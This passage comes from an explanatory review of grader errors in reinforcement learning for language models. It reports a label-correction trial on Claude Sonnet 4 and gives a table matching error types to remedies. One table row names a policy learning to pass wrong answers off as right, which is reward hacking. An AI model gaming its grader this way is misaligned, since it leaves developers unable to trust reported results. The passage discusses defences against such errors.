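Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It added 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers tried only one simple way of reading them. So far, the large gains have come from small models and from tasks with two possible answers.

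### Matching the remedy to the error

According to Gupta and Joshi, no remedy has been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. A developer therefore needs to know which errors a grader makes before choosing a remedy.

| Error | Remedy with some evidence | What it requires |
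|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes by the grader | Gradient correction | Estimated error rates |
| A fixed teacher's ordinary mistakes | Trust functions or selective training | True labels from related tasks |
| Teachers unfamiliar with the new data | Learned weights over several teachers | Teachers that make different mistakes |
| Right answers rejected for their format | A small model that rechecks rejections | A check on its wrong acceptances |
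| Wrong answers the policy learns to pass off as right | A critic trained with the policy, or a retrained grader | Limits on the critic, or a supply of known wrong acceptances |
| A majority answer that is consistently wrong | True labels for chosen problems, or formal proofs | A way to find the doubtful problems, or problems that software can check |
| Mistakes in the answer key | Rechecking the key | A more reliable source of answers |
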